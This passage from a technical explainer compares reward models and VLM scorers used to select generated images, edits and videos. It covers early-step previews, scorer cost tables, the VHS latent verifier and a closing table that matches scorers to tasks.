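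EditReward did better with 10 candidates than with 100. The 10 were chosen by a text-similarity score that favoured the original wording of the prompt. Each pool of 100 contained about 17 candidates with that wording on average, so the 10 usually shared the same prompt and differed only in their seeds. The larger pool may have given EditReward more chances to pick edits that it overrates, or the reworded prompts may have changed more of the picture. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

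If the user marks the region to edit, a program can compare the rest of each candidate with the original. A developer could reject candidates that change too much outside the marked region and rank the others with EditReward. Preservation can't be the only criterion, because an unedited copy of the original would meet it perfectly.

### Video and unfinished images

Video adds requirements that no single frame can show, such as smooth motion and a face that stays the same. If an image scorer rates each frame separately and the scores are averaged, a clip of attractive frames may score highly even though the background jumps. The scorer therefore needs several frames, in order, as input.

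A clip also takes much more computation to generate than a picture, which makes it tempting to score candidates early and stop the bad ones. But early frames are noisy, and scorers trained on finished pictures can misjudge them. Fan and colleagues measured this problem on still images. At any step, a flow model can estimate the finished image as

preview = x − t · v(x, t, c)

with the same symbols as in the sampling formula: x is the noisy image, t the time and v the network's output for prompt c. The result is blurry but often already shows how many objects there will be and where.

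One test used previews from step 8 of 40 to measure how often each scorer ranked a candidate that would end up correct above one that would end up wrong. On position prompts, ImageReward was right 54% of the time and HPSv2.1 53%, both close to guessing, while Keystone's questions were right 79% of the time. On counting prompts, ImageReward was right 61% of the time, HPSv2.1 73% and Keystone's questions 84%.

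This allows selection with less computation. Keystone starts eight images, keeps the best four at step 8 and the best two at step 16, then finishes those two and returns the better one. This takes 144 network evaluations, compared with 320 for ordinary best-of-8, and 81.9% of the returned images were correct, compared with 82.0%. With ImageReward as the scorer, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.1%.

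If video generators determine the layout as early as this image model does, questions about objects and positions could also work early in video generation. Motion would still need to be checked in the finished clip, because the early steps may not determine it.

### The cost of scoring

A slow scorer leaves time for fewer candidates, so speed matters when designing one. The table shows measurements by Riise and colleagues on images from Infinity-2B, which takes 800 milliseconds to generate each image.

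| Scorer | Time per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 14 ms | 1.6 GB |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19 ms | 1.6 GB |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 1.7 GB |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion parameters) | 500 ms | 15.3 GB |

The VLM is 20 times slower than ImageReward, but generating the images takes most of the time with either. In about ten seconds, a system can generate and score eight images with the VLM or 12 with ImageReward. Four extra candidates rarely make up for a scorer that can't tell whether an image meets the requirement, so the VLM is the better choice for prompts that specify positions. For colour, shape and texture, ImageReward was slightly better at selection in tests.

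A fast scorer can also make a shortlist for a slower one. With 64 candidates, scoring all of them with ImageReward and then the best eight with the VLM takes 5.6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for scoring all 64 with the VLM. But the shortlist has to keep the right images. If 5% of candidates have the correct layout, a pool of 64 contains at least one 96% of the time. If ImageReward's scores are unrelated to layout, its shortlist of eight contains at least one only 34% of the time, and the VLM can't recover images that the shortlist left out.

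A scorer that calls an external service can be cheap but slow. Jev charged less than a tenth of a cent for the 14 calls in Keystone's shortcut, but the median call took 8.4 seconds. The calls run in three rounds, so the user may wait about 25 seconds for the scorer alone.

The balance shifts with generators that finish an image in one step, because scoring can then take longer than generation. Bucciarelli and colleagues designed Verifier on Hidden States (VHS) for this case. An ordinary VLM needs the generator to finish its compressed image, decode it into pixels, and pass those pixels through a second network that compresses them again. VHS skips most of this work:

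1. The generator, SANA-Sprint, runs only its first eight layers out of 20 for each candidate.
2. A small connector network converts the internal values at that point into a form that a language model can use.
3. The language model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, estimates whether the image will match the prompt.
4. Only the winning candidate goes through the remaining layers and becomes a picture.

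Each candidate takes 102 milliseconds, 63% less than the 277 for a similar VLM that examines finished pictures. Finishing the winner takes about another 155 milliseconds, so a whole selection takes 34% less time with two candidates and 54% less with six.

Bucciarelli and colleagues compared the two on GenEval with equal time. Without selection, SANA-Sprint scored 71.6%.

| Time allowed | Ordinary VLM | VHS |
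|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best-of-2) | 78.1% (best-of-4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best-of-4) | 80.5% (best-of-9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best-of-6) | 80.9% (best-of-15) |

When each scored four candidates, the ordinary VLM was slightly more accurate than VHS, 78.8% to 78.1%. VHS's advantage comes from scoring more candidates, and it shrinks as extra candidates become less useful. On a second generator, a one-step version of PixArt-α, the two performed about equally well.

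VHS reads one generator's internal values, so a developer who switches to a different architecture has to retrain it. Smaller updates seem not to require retraining. After Bucciarelli and colleagues fine-tuned SANA-Sprint on a set of attractive images, both scorers selected fewer correct pictures, but VHS's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.4 points. GenEval's judge supplied both the training labels and the test results, so the accuracy figures may reflect training towards the benchmark, though the time savings don't depend on the judge.

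### Matching scorers to tasks

| Task | Suitable scorer | Known failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive pictures with few fixed requirements | ImageReward or HPSv3 | Prefers polish even when the user asks for grain or gloom | Include prompts for rough or bleak images in the test |
| Counts, colours and positions | A strong VLM with one question per requirement | Large numbers; mistakes in the question list | Count by hand, and read a sample of the questions |
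| Written words | OCR, plus a VLM question about placement | Correct words in the wrong place; stray text elsewhere | Look at the whole picture as well as the reading |
| A house style | Rules learned from a few hundred choices | Rules that reward an accidental feature of the examples | Read the rules, and test them on new pairs |
| A particular person, pet or product | Identity, prompt match and novelty, as in DCAL | Copies the reference photographs | View the selected images together as a set |
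| Edited pictures | EditReward, with a limit on changes outside the edited region | Improves the edit but damages the rest | Compare the unedited region with the original |
| Video | Questions about layout early on, then a scorer that sees frames in order | Misreads noisy frames; overlooks jerky motion | Finish and watch some clips that the early check rejected |
| Fast selection with a one-step generator | A latent scorer such as VHS | Works with one generator; may learn the benchmark judge's mistakes | Retest after each generator update, with a different judge |
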